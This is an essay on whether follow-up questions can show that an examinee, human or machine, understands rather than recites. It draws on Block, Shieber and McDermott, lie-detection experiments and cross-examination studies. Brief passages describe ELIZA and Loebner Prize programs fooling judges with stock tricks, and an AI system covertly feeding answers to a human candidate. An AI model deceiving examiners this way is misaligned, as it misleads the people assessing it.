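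A student could easily have learned from someone's notes that "spring day" doesn't scan. But that answer doesn't work for "winter's day", which has the right rhythm, so the machine needs a reason based on meaning, such as that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Mr Pickwick is a counterexample, because he wouldn't mind being compared to Christmas, so the machine has to say more exactly what it meant. The question about the offline handheld likewise requires the hospital's reviewer to go beyond a memorised answer.

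Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss the machine as a mere recording if it could keep giving answers as good as these. But Turing invented the dialogue, and it doesn't show why a machine with enough recordings couldn't have produced it.

### Why memory should run out

The usual explanation goes like this:

1. Each follow-up question multiplies the number of exchanges that might take place.
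2. After a few follow-ups, there are too many possible exchanges for anyone to have memorised good answers for more than a small share of them.
3. So a person who keeps answering well must be relying on something other than memorised answers.

Suppose an examiner has ten possible opening questions, and every answer could lead to any of ten follow-ups. There are then 100 possible sequences of two questions and a million of six. The examiner asks only six questions, but someone relying on memory alone would have to prepare for all million sequences to be sure of passing.

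The conclusion is only that the person is using something other than memory. Whether that something is understanding is a further step.

### A machine with a reply to everything

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that could answer every follow-up question from memory. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour typed conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagined programmers listing every conversation in which one side's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say. When the examiner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the examiner responds, the machine does the same with the three lines typed so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

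This machine would do as well in a one-hour viva as Aunt Bertha, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. In principle, a person with a photographic memory and no grasp of philosophy could also hold a brilliant philosophical conversation if a team of philosophers had supplied the lines.

Block argues that it doesn't matter whether anyone could build the machine, because his target is the definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies. A machine with that capacity but no intelligence would refute the definition even if it could never be built. The obstacle to building it is the number of possible conversations. Block supposes that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour has room for 100 of them, which gives $10^{1500}$ conversations, far more than the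 number of particles in the universe.

That is a fair reply in an argument about what intelligence is. But an examiner is trying to judge whether a particular person might be reciting, and can safely ignore methods that need more storage than could fit in the universe.

### What a sample of conversations can prove

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber turned this practical point into a calculation, briefly in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006) and in full in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He accepts that the Aunt Bertha machine is logically possible, but argues that questioning can rule it out with only a tiny chance of error.

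The idea comes from interactive proofs, in which a questioner becomes convinced of a claim through a series of questions and answers. In Shieber's example, a prover claims that two large networks of points joined by lines are different, rather than one network drawn in two ways. The questioner secretly picks one, redraws it with the points rearranged, and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the new drawing matches both and the prover can only guess. A prover who guesses will pass one round half the time and 20 rounds in a row about once in a million attempts.

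Shieber offers this as an analogy for questioning, not a formal result. Only the reasoning from a random sample to the whole carries over. If three out of four darts thrown at random at a board land in the red area, the red area might still be quite small. If 75 out of 100 do, it almost certainly covers more than half the board.

In place of the board, Shieber puts the set of all possible conversations, including those that nobody will ever have. A person has a general ability to converse if they would respond sensibly in more than a certain share of these, the threshold $t_l$. The examiner draws $k$ conversations at random and passes anyone who responds sensibly in a larger share of the sample, the pass mark $t_s$. The chance that someone below the threshold passes by luck is less than

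$$e^{-ck}, \quad \text{where} \quad c = \frac{(t_l - t_s)^2}{2(1 - t_l)}$$

With a threshold of 1/2 and a pass mark of 3/4, $c$ is $(1/4)^2$ divided by 1, or 1/16.

The true chance of passing is lower than this formula gives. The last column below gives the exact chance for someone who would respond sensibly in half of all conversations, the hardest case to catch.

| Conversations drawn | Ceiling from the formula | Exact chance of a lucky pass |
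|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 31% |
| 20 | 29% | 2% |
| 100 | 1 in 500 | 3 in 10 million |
| 300 | 7 in a billion | less than 1 in $10^{18}$ |

Both of Shieber's papers give the chance for 300 conversations as 1 in $10^{10}$, but the formula gives a figure about 70 times as large. This slip does not weaken the argument, because the exact chance is far below both figures.

Each unit in the sample is a whole conversation, so even 20 would be a lot to ask of a busy reviewer. The hospital would also want someone who can handle much more than half of what might come up. With a threshold of 90% and a pass mark of 95%, $c$ falls to 1/80, and the examiner needs five times as many conversations for the same ceiling. Shieber is right that changing the thresholds doesn't change the form of the argument, but the hospital has to pay for the extra sessions.

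### How long memory could last

So far the calculation shows only that a person would respond well in most conversations, and they might have memorised all their replies. To rule that out, Shieber compares the storage needed with the storage available. Memorised replies take up space in proportion to the number of conversations they cover. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so replies for half of them soon need an impossible amount of space.

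Shieber generously lets the memoriser use the whole universe for storage. Physics suggests that the smallest region that could hold one bit (a single 0 or 1) is about $10^{-35}$ metres across, so the universe could hold at most $10^{184}$ bits, which Shieber rounds up to $10^{200}$. Ordinary English carries roughly one bit per character, so each extra character doubles the number of likely texts. Since $10^{200}$ is about $2^{664}$, the universe could not store every likely text longer than about 670 characters, or 140 words. Speaking 140 words takes less than a minute at 200 words a minute.

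The limit hardly depends on how much information the universe can store. If the universe could hold $10^{1200}$ bits, the limit would rise only to about 800 words, or four minutes. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) recalculated the original limit as 37 seconds, or 27 seconds after allowing for the time that signals take to cross such a huge machine. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than six seconds.

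These limits are short because the examiner may ask anything, and the machine must have memorised a reply to everything the examiner might ask. They don't mean that six seconds of questioning would expose every bluffer. Turing predicted that by about 2000, computers with about a billion bits of storage would play the game well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Such a computer would have had far too little storage for the Aunt Bertha table, so it would have needed another way to answer.

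Shieber is careful about this. The calculation defeats one objection to judging intelligence by conversation, and leaves open that another might succeed.

### Whether the table would be mindless

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, criticises Block on a different ground, arguing that even if the table existed, nobody could simply assume it was mindless.

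Suppose someone has written a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and is as intelligent as she is. Software engineers often make a program faster by computing parts of it in advance. A computer could do this to the whole Bertha program by recording the program's reply to every possible first message, then to every possible second message, and so on until the hour runs out. The table would be the resulting vast list of rules of the form "if the examiner has typed this and then that, reply as follows". None of these changes alters the program's behaviour, so McDermott asks at which point its intelligence is supposed to have disappeared.

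McDermott also argues that the table can't have come from a team of writers imagining every conversation, as Block pictured. Such a table would record the writers' minds, and the examiner would in effect be talking to them after a delay.

Someone who shares Block's intuition has at least two answers. Intelligence might fade over many steps without vanishing at any one of them, as a man can go bald without any single hair making the difference. The computer also has to run the Bertha program to work out Bertha's replies in advance, so perhaps the thinking happens then and the table only stores the results. McDermott acknowledges that the criticism also assumes a computer model of a mind could be intelligent. The criticism therefore makes the toaster comparison look hasty, but doesn't show that the table would be intelligent.

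### A reviewer with 30 prepared answers

A person can store far less information than the universe can, so in one way the argument is much stronger against people than against Block's machine. But the hospital's examiner can only ask about one plan with three stages, and there are perhaps only a few dozen sensible opening questions. Whether a person could memorise enough answers depends on both how much they can remember and how many lines of questioning are possible.

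Suppose there are 40 likely opening questions and the reviewer has memorised answers to 30. The examiner draws four at random. The chance that the reviewer is ready for all four is

$$\frac{30}{40} \times \frac{29}{39} \times \frac{28}{38} \times \frac{27}{37} \approx 0.30$$

Now suppose the examiner follows each answer with one of five possible questions, also chosen at random, and that the reviewer has prepared for one of the five. The chance of being ready for everything becomes

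$$0.30 \times \left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^4 \approx 0.0005$$

or about 1 in 2,000. Four short follow-up questions have turned a decent gamble into a hopeless one.

Real examiners may be more forgiving. If a rehearsed reviewer has to answer well on only three of the four lines of questioning, the chance of passing is about 74% without follow-ups and about 1.2% with them.

A reviewer can also prepare more. Learning all five follow-ups to each of the 30 openings would take 150 more answers and bring the chance back up to 30%. That is a lot of work, though student pilots faced a published bank of 915 questions. A second round of follow-ups would require another 750 answers and a third another 3,750, for a total of 4,680 including the 30 opening answers. So pursuing one answer through several questions is better than asking one follow-up about each of several answers, at least for catching someone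 who has prepared thoroughly.

These sums count a separate answer for every question, which overstates how much someone would have to memorise. An examiner might ask about a handheld in a lift, one in a basement and one with a faulty aerial, and "its orders will go to the old database" would answer all three. Vague answers cover even more questions. "We would pause and check with the database team" sounds sensible in reply to almost any question about what might go wrong. The difficulty of memorising depends on how many different answers the questions require, so an examiner gains little from asking a hundred variations on the same problem.

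### If the examiner doesn't choose at random

Shieber's bound requires the examiner to draw conversations independently, with every possible conversation equally likely. No human examiner does this, because nobody has a list of all possible follow-ups to draw from and examiners have habits, such as the preference for recall questions that observers found in Ulm and Dhaka.

In the hospital example, suppose the reviewer has prepared an answer to the most obvious follow-up to each opening, and the examiner asks that follow-up 60% of the time instead of 20%. The reviewer's chance of being ready for every question rises from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 26, even though the reviewer hasn't learned any more answers.

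But an examiner who chooses questions deliberately can also do better than one who picks them at random. Shieber mentions in a footnote that a judge who bases new tests on the results of earlier ones might, in theory, make far fewer errors. An examiner who hears a weak answer and presses on it is doing this informally. However, the formula then no longer applies, so nobody can say exactly how likely a lucky pass is.

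The formula also does not depend on the questions being follow-ups. It would apply just as well to written papers drawn at random from a huge secret collection.

### If the examiner misjudges the answers

All these calculations assume that the examiner can tell a good answer from a bad one. Block gives a reason to doubt this. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it would ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It understood nothing, but it was good at fooling people in short conversations. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

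The program relied on a few tricks that worked on almost any input, rather than a large store of answers. Block suggests that a small table combined with such tricks might do as well as most people, since real people get bored, lose the thread and ramble. McDermott objects that nobody had come close to building such a system, and calculates that a full table would need about $10^{367}$ branches for every message from the examiner. Over 50 exchanges that comes to roughly $10^{18,350}$ (the paper gives $10^{17,500}$), and a few tricks would barely reduce it.

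That objection is strong when a person can question a machine freely for an hour. But a few memorised answers and some tricks may be enough in a short viva on a narrow subject. McDermott describes the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversation programs in which interviews usually lasted five minutes. Some contestants advised inventing a zany character, asking the judges about themselves, and using up the time with long prepared speeches. A human candidate in a viva can use at least the last two of these tactics.

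A lenient examiner can undo the benefit of asking more questions. A reviewer who can properly answer half of the possible questions, and must get 15 out of 20 right, has a 2% chance of passing if the examiner marks every answer correctly. The chance rises to 30% if the examiner accepts a third of the bad answers. If the examiner accepts half of them, the reviewer will seem to be right three quarters of the time, which is the pass mark, and will pass at least about half the time however many questions the examiner asks.

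Examiners can also be too harsh. Block worries that human judges might reject an intelligent machine because of its "machinish" style, and the hospital's examiner might likewise reject a reviewer who speaks haltingly. A good candidate can also fail a short session by chance. If the pass mark is 75%, someone who can answer 90% of all possible questions has about a 5% chance of failing a session of four questions, and about a 1% chance of failing one of 20.

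### Why a transcript proves less

Shieber gives two warnings that apply to people as much as to machines. One is that an interactive proof convinces only the person who chose the questions. In the example of the two networks, the prover's answers convince the questioner because the questioner knows that the choices were random and secret. Anyone else reading the record sees only a list of correct answers, which the prover and questioner could have agreed on beforehand.

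Conversations have the same weakness. Programmers call a demonstration "cooked" if the presenter asks only questions that the program handles well. A cooked demonstration can impress an audience while proving nothing to the people who arranged it. Shieber thinks people can be certain that a demonstration isn't cooked only if they ask the questions themselves.

So a transcript of the reviewer's answers about the handhelds would be weak evidence to a hospital director with reason to distrust the examiner. The examiner might have sent the questions over the night before, or avoided subjects the reviewer found difficult. One of Shieber's referees pointed out that published experiments have the same problem, since readers don't run them. Shieber replied that readers trust the publishing system, partly because false results tend to fail when others repeat the experiment. The hospital could add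 a similar check by having a second examiner, whom the first can't brief, question a few of the reviewers again.

### Hidden helpers

A hidden helper also defeats the test. Block describes Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, black in one game and white in the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so the two are really playing each other, and Jones looks like a genius. Shieber gives a six-line program that does the same with two examiners, passing each one's messages to the other so that both have a sensible conversation.

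More follow-up questions don't help if a helper is supplying the answers. Memorised answers run out because someone had to prepare them before hearing the questions, whereas a helper can hear and think about each question as it is asked. Block makes this distinction with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because someone at the other end can hear the speaker.

The hospital's reviewer might be getting answers from a colleague through an earpiece or, in a remote session, from an AI system that puts them on the screen. If that system also wrote the plan, it may well answer questions about offline handhelds better than anyone at the hospital. The examiner would then be testing the system's understanding of the plan instead of the reviewer's. To prevent this, the hospital has to cut the reviewer off from any helper, for example by questioning them in person and without devices.

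## Experiments on unexpected questions and prepared answers

Most direct tests of whether unexpected questions expose prepared answers come from research on lying. A liar who expects an interview prepares a cover story, much as a reviewer might rehearse answers about a plan. Researchers decide who lies, so they can count how often an interviewer judges correctly. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) cites a review of 206 studies in which people using no special techniques correctly identified truths and lies 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

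### A lunch that never happened

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) interviewed pairs of people, one person at a time, about having lunch together in a restaurant. The truthful pairs had eaten there, while the lying pairs had to pretend they had. Every pair had a chance to prepare.

Vrij, Granhag and colleagues describe the questions in a later review, also called *Outsmarting the Liars*. The interviewer first asked questions anybody would expect, such as what the two of them did in the restaurant. The interviewer then asked harder questions about where the nearest other diners sat and who finished eating first, and finally asked for a sketch of the restaurant's layout.

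Two people who had lunch together should give similar answers. On the expected questions, the similarity between partners' answers distinguished liars from truth-tellers no better than chance. Comparing partners' sketches and their answers about where things were worked better, correctly classifying up to 80% of pairs.

Bennett and Bennett's *Say It. Draw It. Act It* (2009), a post on a trial lawyers' blog, gives separate figures for liars and truth-tellers. The questions about where things were identified 80% of the lying pairs but also wrongly flagged 40% of the truthful ones. The sketches identified 75% of the lying pairs and wrongly flagged 20% of the truthful ones. People who did have lunch together can easily disagree about where the next table was. Average accuracy was 70% for the questions and about 78% for the sketches.

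The post also quotes Vrij and colleagues on the only earlier study of such pairs, in which the liars, who had agreed on a story beforehand, gave accounts that matched better than the truth-tellers' did. Truthful people often don't prepare. *Getting into the Minds of Pairs of Liars and Truth Tellers* (Vrij, Mann and colleagues, 2010), another study, of 20 lying and 20 truthful pairs, found that more of the liars had prepared. So very consistent answers to obvious questions can be a sign of rehearsal.

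### Why surprise should cost a liar more

The proposed explanation is cognitive load, or mental effort. A truthful person who gets an unexpected question can search their memory for the answer. A liar has to invent one, make it fit everything they have already said, and remember it in case the question comes up again, all while hiding the truth and trying to look honest. So an unexpected question should take more effort for the liar than for the truth-teller, and the liar's answers should become shorter, vaguer or less consistent.

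A liar can always say "I can't remember", but Vrij and colleagues point out that this looks suspicious if the question is about something central. A person might forget the colour of the napkins, but not whether they sat inside or outside.

Sketches are hard to fake for a related reason. Someone describing an invented office can mention a filing cabinet without saying where it stands, but to draw the cabinet they have to choose a place for it. In one experiment that Vrij and colleagues describe, liars and truth-tellers described their offices in equal detail, but the liars drew theirs in less detail. In another, 31 people playing secret agents collected a device from a contact, and about half then had to lie about where they got it. When asked to draw the scene, 12 of the 15 truth-tellers included the contact, but only 2 of the 16 liars did, apparently because they were inventing a place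 and didn't think to include people.

In an Italian experiment reported in *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies* (Melis, Ursino and colleagues, 2024), 30 students memorised the details of a fictitious person and answered questions as that person, while 30 others answered as themselves. The real owner of an identity could easily answer the unexpected questions. An example from earlier research is whether Venice is the chief town of the region where you live. Someone who has learned the name of "their" home town may never have thought about its region.

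The students with false identities took longer to answer and made more mistakes, on expected questions as well as unexpected ones. An algorithm correctly classified 98% of the participants from their response times and errors. But an examiner can't time pauses that precisely by ear. The students also had no reward for lying well and had only just learned their false identities.

### Interviewers who couldn't tell

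Parkhouse and Ormerod tested whether interviewers notice the differences that appear in transcripts and recordings. They sent 60 students at the University of Sussex to fetch box files from a room on a remote side of the campus. Another 60 stayed behind with the same instructions and map, and had five minutes to invent a story about having gone. All 120 expected an extra £5 if they convinced the interviewer. Ten psychology doctoral students, trained for the task, each interviewed 12 people without knowing who was lying.

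Every interview had ten fixed questions. The first five were the same for everyone and fairly obvious, such as which route the person took. A third of the interviewees then got five more obvious questions. Another third got questions about planning, such as what they would have done if they couldn't get in through the main door. The rest got questions about places and times, such as where the boxes were in relation to the door, and had to retell the task in reverse order.

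In a second experiment, 111 visitors to a university open day read transcripts of some of these interviews and judged them too.

| Last five questions | Liars caught by interviewers | Truth-tellers interviewers wrongly accused | Liars caught by readers | Truth-tellers readers wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 20% | 25% | 43% | 40% |
| About planning | 40% | 40% | 58% | 42% |
| About places and times | 55% | 25% | 70% | 33% |

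With the expected questions, the interviewers believed almost everyone and accused slightly more truth-tellers than liars. With the planning questions, they did no better than chance. They were most accurate with the questions about places and times, at 65% correct overall, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Parkhouse and Ormerod conclude that unexpected questions help people who read the interview afterwards, but not the person asking them. The evidence for that difference is weak. On places and times, the readers and interviewers were right about equally often, 68% and 65% of the time. The readers' result is statistically significant mainly because they made 222 judgements, while the interviewers made 40. The readers' judgements came from only 20 interviews, so they are weaker evidence about liars in general than judgements of 222 separate interviews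 would be. A fairer reading is that questions about places and times probably helped both groups a little, and that questions about planning hardly helped either.

The results give less support to the proposed explanation. Unexpected questions raised difficulty ratings by about one point on a seven-point scale for liars and truth-tellers alike, although liars found their interviews harder overall (4.5, against 2.3 for truth-tellers). The surprise may have been too mild to show a difference, since interviewees rated the unexpected questions 5.4 and even the "expected" ones 4.1 on a scale where 7 meant completely unexpected. Truth-tellers may also have struggled because an unexpected question is easy for them only if they noticed the answer at the time, and they had never paid attention to where the boxes were.

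Other tests have also failed. Parkhouse and Ormerod describe one in which liars gave less detail than truth-tellers on the expected questions but just as much on the unexpected ones, the reverse of the prediction. Melis and colleagues describe another, by Jupe and colleagues, in which people with false identities weren't exposed by the kinds of detail that should have exposed them.

### How large the effect is

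*A cognitive approach to lie detection*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Vrij, Fisher and Blank, combined the results of many studies on three techniques: making the interview mentally harder, encouraging people to say more, and asking unexpected questions. Average accuracy was 71% with these techniques, compared with 56% for standard interviews.

Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta‐analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, reanalysed the same data and found a much smaller advantage. They object, among other things, that the 71% combines people's judgements of who was lying with statistical classifications. For the classifications, researchers measured features of the answers, such as the number of details, and found the rule that best separated liars from truth-tellers. A rule fitted to one set of interviews will usually do less well on the next, and an interviewer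 doesn't have such a rule anyway. Parkhouse and Ormerod report separate averages of 78% for the statistical classifications and 62% for people.

Levine and colleagues also object that accuracy in the standard interviews was unusually low, which makes any alternative look good. For example, in an experiment that Vrij and colleagues describe, observers caught 60% of liars who had to tell their story in reverse order, but only 42% of those who told it normally. Vrij and colleagues acknowledge that 42% is well below the usual rate, so the 18-point gain looks less impressive.

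Mac Giolla and Luke (2020), in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy*, looked only at human judgements and found an average accuracy of 60%. Correcting for the fact that studies that find nothing are less likely to be published lowered the average to 55%, with a margin of error that includes 50%. Observers who knew which signs to look for were right 76% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't, so good questions seem to help only if the listener knows what a bad answer sounds like.

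Both meta-analyses cover the whole approach, including reverse-order storytelling, so the effect of unexpected questions alone could be larger or smaller.

### The airport trial

The Sussex interviewers had to stick to their ten questions even when an answer sounded odd. *Finding a needle in a haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015) reports an earlier trial in which airport security agents could pursue odd answers. The agents did much better than the Sussex interviewers.

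According to Bower's *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers*, the trial involved 162 security agents at seven major European airports. Ormerod and Dando randomly chose 79 of them for a week of lessons and a week of training on the job, and all but two passed the course. The other 83 carried on with the standard interview, in which agents ask a fixed list of questions and look for signs of nervousness. Passengers knew this list well, and Dando and Ormerod (2020) report seeing frequent flyers answer questions before the agent had finished asking them, in *Aviation security by consent using the Controlled Cognitive Engagement (CCE) alternative screening*.

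The trained agents used a method called controlled cognitive engagement, which has three stages:

1. The agent chats with the passenger to put them at ease and see how they normally talk.
2. The agent asks open questions that are hard to predict, which commit the passenger to a particular account.
3. The agent tests this account with a question the passenger should be able to answer if it is true, and watches for a change in behaviour.

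For example, if a passenger mentions having studied at Oxford, the agent could ask how to get from the train station to the university by public transport. A former student can probably answer without thinking, but someone who learned the name of a college and a degree subject the night before may have much less to say. The agent goes through the stages three times, on different topics, before deciding whether to let the passenger through.

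Over eight months, 204 mock passengers joined the queues with false stories about themselves. They included acting students and undercover detectives, according to AviationPros' *Lying about security*. Each had a week to research the story and practise it with an experimenter, and was paid about $95, or twice that for getting past the agent. The agents met one mock passenger for every 1,000 genuine ones.

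The trained agents caught 66% of the mock passengers they interviewed, and the other agents caught less than 5%. Bower reports that both groups flagged less than 1% of genuine passengers, so the trained agents weren't simply suspicious of everybody. Nobody knows how many of the genuine passengers were lying, but false alarms were rare even if all of them were honest.

Even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when liars are rare. Suppose agents flag 0.5% of genuine passengers. Among 100,000 genuine passengers and 100 mock ones, they would flag 500 genuine passengers and 66 mock ones, so only about one in nine of those flagged would be lying. That is acceptable if the consequence is a second interview, but less so if it is a missed flight. False alarms are less of a concern for the hospital, because rehearsed reviewers are probably much more common than passengers with false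 identities.

Both kinds of interview took about three minutes in Dando and Ormerod's sample of 120 genuine passengers at Heathrow. In the new ones, the trained agents asked about ten questions instead of 27, and passengers said about 200 words instead of 26. Passengers also enjoyed the new interviews more, though one called the personal questions "odd".

### Why the airport results were better

In the Sussex experiment, interviewers who asked about places and times caught 55% of the liars, not far below the 66% caught in the airport trial. But they also accused 25% of the truth-tellers, while the airport agents flagged less than 1% of genuine passengers.

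One likely reason is that honest passengers were talking about their own jobs, families and journeys, which they had known for years, while honest students at Sussex were talking about a room they had seen once. Follow-up questions probably helped too, since an agent who heard a vague answer could give an honest passenger another chance to explain. Agents who expect nearly everyone to be honest will also need more evidence before they stop someone.

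The trial can't separate these causes because the trained agents asked different questions from the others, looked for different things, and had just spent two weeks learning about deception. To isolate the effect of unpredictability, Ormerod and Dando would have needed a third group of agents who had the same training but asked good questions from a list that passengers could learn in advance.

Bower also quotes the psychologist Mark Frank, who points out that the mock passengers were in no danger of arrest. Real smugglers might be more nervous and easier to catch, or they might prepare for longer than a week. Ormerod and Dando, who ran the trial, also have a financial interest in the method, which they developed and sell through a company.

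Outside experts quoted in Inside Science's *New Airport Screening Method Catches More Than 20 Times As Many Liars* (2014) disagreed about whether airports should adopt the method yet. Timothy Levine, who later criticised the meta-analysis, called the results "jaw-dropping" if taken at face value and thought airports should use the method while tracking how it performed. Judee Burgoon, who studies communication, wanted more validation first.

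### What practice achieves

Preparation helps with questions that people expect. CREST's *Unexpected Question Guide*, written for investigators, notes that planned lies usually contain fewer verbal signs of deception than spontaneous ones, but that planning works only if the liar guesses the questions. Vrij and colleagues suggest that unexpected questions should be immune to countermeasures, because nobody can prepare for a question they don't expect. That holds only until people learn of the question, and anyone who reads about the restaurant experiment can agree on a seating plan before their next interview.

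The airport method may be harder to prepare for, because its questions depend on the passenger's own story. Inside Science reports that mock passengers who went through security several times were caught repeatedly. They must have learned how the interviews worked, but they couldn't predict what the next agent would ask about.

Candidates for medical boards also practise the format, in mock oral examinations. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) reviews 102 studies of oral examinations in medicine and related fields, 18 of which involved mock examinations. It reports improved pass rates, in a range of 50% to 100%. But this range combines the results of training, standardisation and new technology, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from practice. Half of the 102 studies also had small samples.

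Even a clear rise in pass rates wouldn't show what trainees had learned from the practice. A trainee surgeon who works through 50 imagined patients with a senior colleague learns to speak calmly and keep to seven minutes a case, but also learns some surgery, because the colleague corrects their mistakes. Trainees who sign up for extra practice may also be the hard-working ones who would have passed anyway.

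An experiment could separate these effects. Half of a group of trainees, chosen at random, would do mock orals. The other half would work through the same cases in writing for the same number of hours, with the same feedback. Everyone would then take a real oral and a written paper about new patients. If the mock orals improved only the oral marks, they would have taught mostly the format, but if they improved the written marks as well, they would also have taught some surgery.

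Learning the format can help. Of the studies that Torab-Miandoab and colleagues reviewed, 41% reported anxiety as a problem. A candidate who understands surgery but freezes in front of an examiner will get a more accurate mark after some practice. But practice could also teach a weak candidate to sound competent. The hospital could reduce this risk by letting every reviewer practise on an invented plan, which would get them used to the questioning without giving them answers about the real plan.

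### How a rehearsed reviewer differs from a liar

A liar knows the truth and hides it, but a reviewer with rehearsed answers may not know that they don't understand the plan. An unexpected question may not require extra effort from them, because they aren't inventing a story or suppressing anything. If asked about an offline handheld, they could immediately and sincerely reply that nobody can place an order during the freeze.

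A reviewer who understands the plan may look worse than one who doesn't. In the lying experiments, honest people only had to remember something, but this reviewer has to work out where the order goes, which takes time. An algorithm like the one Melis and colleagues used, which treats long pauses as suspicious, could easily score a quick wrong answer higher than a slow correct one.

At Sussex, a planning question about a locked door was useless for catching liars, because a student who had never left the building could work out what to do from the map and instructions. But it would be a good question for testing whether someone understood the task, since the liars who gave sensible answers presumably did. The poor record of "what if" questions in lie detection is therefore no reason for the hospital's examiner to reject them.

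A technique for detecting false opinions would be even more misleading for judging reviewers. Vrij and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first argued for an opinion they claimed to hold and then argued against it. Truth-tellers said more for their own side, while liars' two answers were about equally long, and this difference correctly classified 75% of the truth-tellers and 78% of the liars. But a reviewer should be able to argue against a plan they approve. The hospital wants someone who can explain at equal length why it should switch databases and what might go wrong, and this technique would probably classify that person as a liar.

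"I don't know" suggests a lie when it comes from a supposed diner who can't say where they sat, but from a reviewer it may be the most useful answer, because the hospital then knows what to check before anyone deletes the old database.

The order of questions may be easier to adopt. In a 2006 experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, which Vrij and colleagues describe, interviewers had evidence about a suspect. Those who had learned to withhold it until the suspect had committed to an account judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for those who used their own methods. The hospital's examiner similarly asked about the freeze before mentioning the handhelds.

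The examiner can also check whether an answer is true, which the Sussex interviewers could not do. Nobody told them what the room looked like, so they had to judge a description of it by how it sounded. The hospital can take a handheld out of signal range, place a test order and see which database receives it.

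## What cross-examination does to true and false testimony

A court can't replay a robbery the way the hospital can place a test order, so it relies heavily on questioning witnesses. John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on the law of evidence, called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Epstein (2007), in *The Great Engine That Couldn't*, found the phrase 411 times in a search of American court decisions.

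### Why courts rely on it

Wigmore thought cross-examination could show that a witness was telling untruths, and could also complete the story by bringing out facts the witness knew but hadn't mentioned. For example, the side that called an eyewitness has much less reason than the other side to ask how dark the street was.

The US Supreme Court has relied on this idea in several decisions that Epstein describes. In 1981 it treated cross-examination as an adequate safeguard against doubtful eyewitness identifications, because the defence lawyer could question the witness and then point out the weaknesses to the jury. In 1988 it accepted the cross-examination of a witness who no longer remembered the event. In 1989 it let a judge stop a defendant from talking to a lawyer during a short break in testimony, reasoning that cross-examination is more likely to reach the truth if the witness hasn't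 just been advised.

*Disorder in the courtroom?*, a review of research on child witnesses (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012), reports that many lawyers also firmly believe cross-examination causes no problems for a truthful witness. The reasoning resembles the argument for follow-up questions, which is that someone who wasn't there will eventually be unable to add to their story. If that is right, witnesses under cross-examination should mostly keep their true answers and give up their false ones.

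### Witnesses who gave up correct answers

In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, Valentine and Maras (2011) studied 22 students who watched a video of a staged theft. Some watched alone. Others discussed the video with a partner, not knowing that the partner had seen a slightly different version, and this made their accounts less accurate. About four weeks later, all of them were cross-examined by a trainee barrister who knew that an imaginary client would benefit if the witnesses changed their accounts on four points.

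Sixteen of the 22 students (73%) changed at least one of the four answers. Three students changed three, and nobody changed all four. Students gave up correct answers as well as incorrect ones, and overall accuracy fell by 26%. The students who had watched alone started out more accurate than the others, but after the cross-examination there was no difference between the groups, which is roughly the opposite of what courts hope for. The study was small, though, and had no group that answered neutral questions after four weeks, so ordinary forgetting may explain some of the errors.

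The evidence on children is more thorough. Zajac and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zajac and Hayne took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked the children what they remembered, along with four yes-or-no questions. Eight months later, the children watched a recording of this interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. For example, the interviewer would tell a child who remembered trying on handcuffs that this probably hadn't happened and that somebody must have told them to say it.

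Under cross-examination, 85% of the children changed at least one answer and 33% changed all four. They were as likely to abandon a correct answer as to correct a mistake. Their final answers were no more accurate than chance, even among children who had got everything right the first time.

Later experiments by members of the same group deal with the most obvious objections:

- Perhaps eight months is simply too long. But children did just as badly when the cross-examination came one to three days after the first interview.
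- Perhaps any second interview makes children less accurate. It does, but the drop was several times larger after cross-examination than when an interviewer merely repeated the original questions.
- Perhaps the questioning damaged the children's memories. But when another adult asked the original questions a week later, accuracy returned to its earlier level.

So the children still remembered the visit, and had probably given the answers the interviewer seemed to want. Nine- and ten-year-olds changed fewer answers than younger children, and were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they still changed 43% of their correct answers.

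Adults can show the same pattern. In a more recent online experiment, 151 people saw a picture story about a thief at a university and answered 20 yes-or-no questions. Three to five days later, they answered again, this time with most of the questions in the style of a cross-examination. They changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones, but accuracy fell from about 77% to about 65% because they had started with many more right answers than wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, they lost about 24 right ones and gained about 12.

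The general rule is simple. If a person starts with a share $p$ of right answers, then abandons a share $r$ of the right ones and corrects a share $w$ of the wrong ones, the questioning makes them more accurate only if

$$(1 - p)\,w > p\,r$$

With 77% of answers right at the start, people would have to be about 3.3 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one to keep overall accuracy from falling. The higher the initial accuracy, the higher this ratio has to be. In this experiment, people were about 1.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer.

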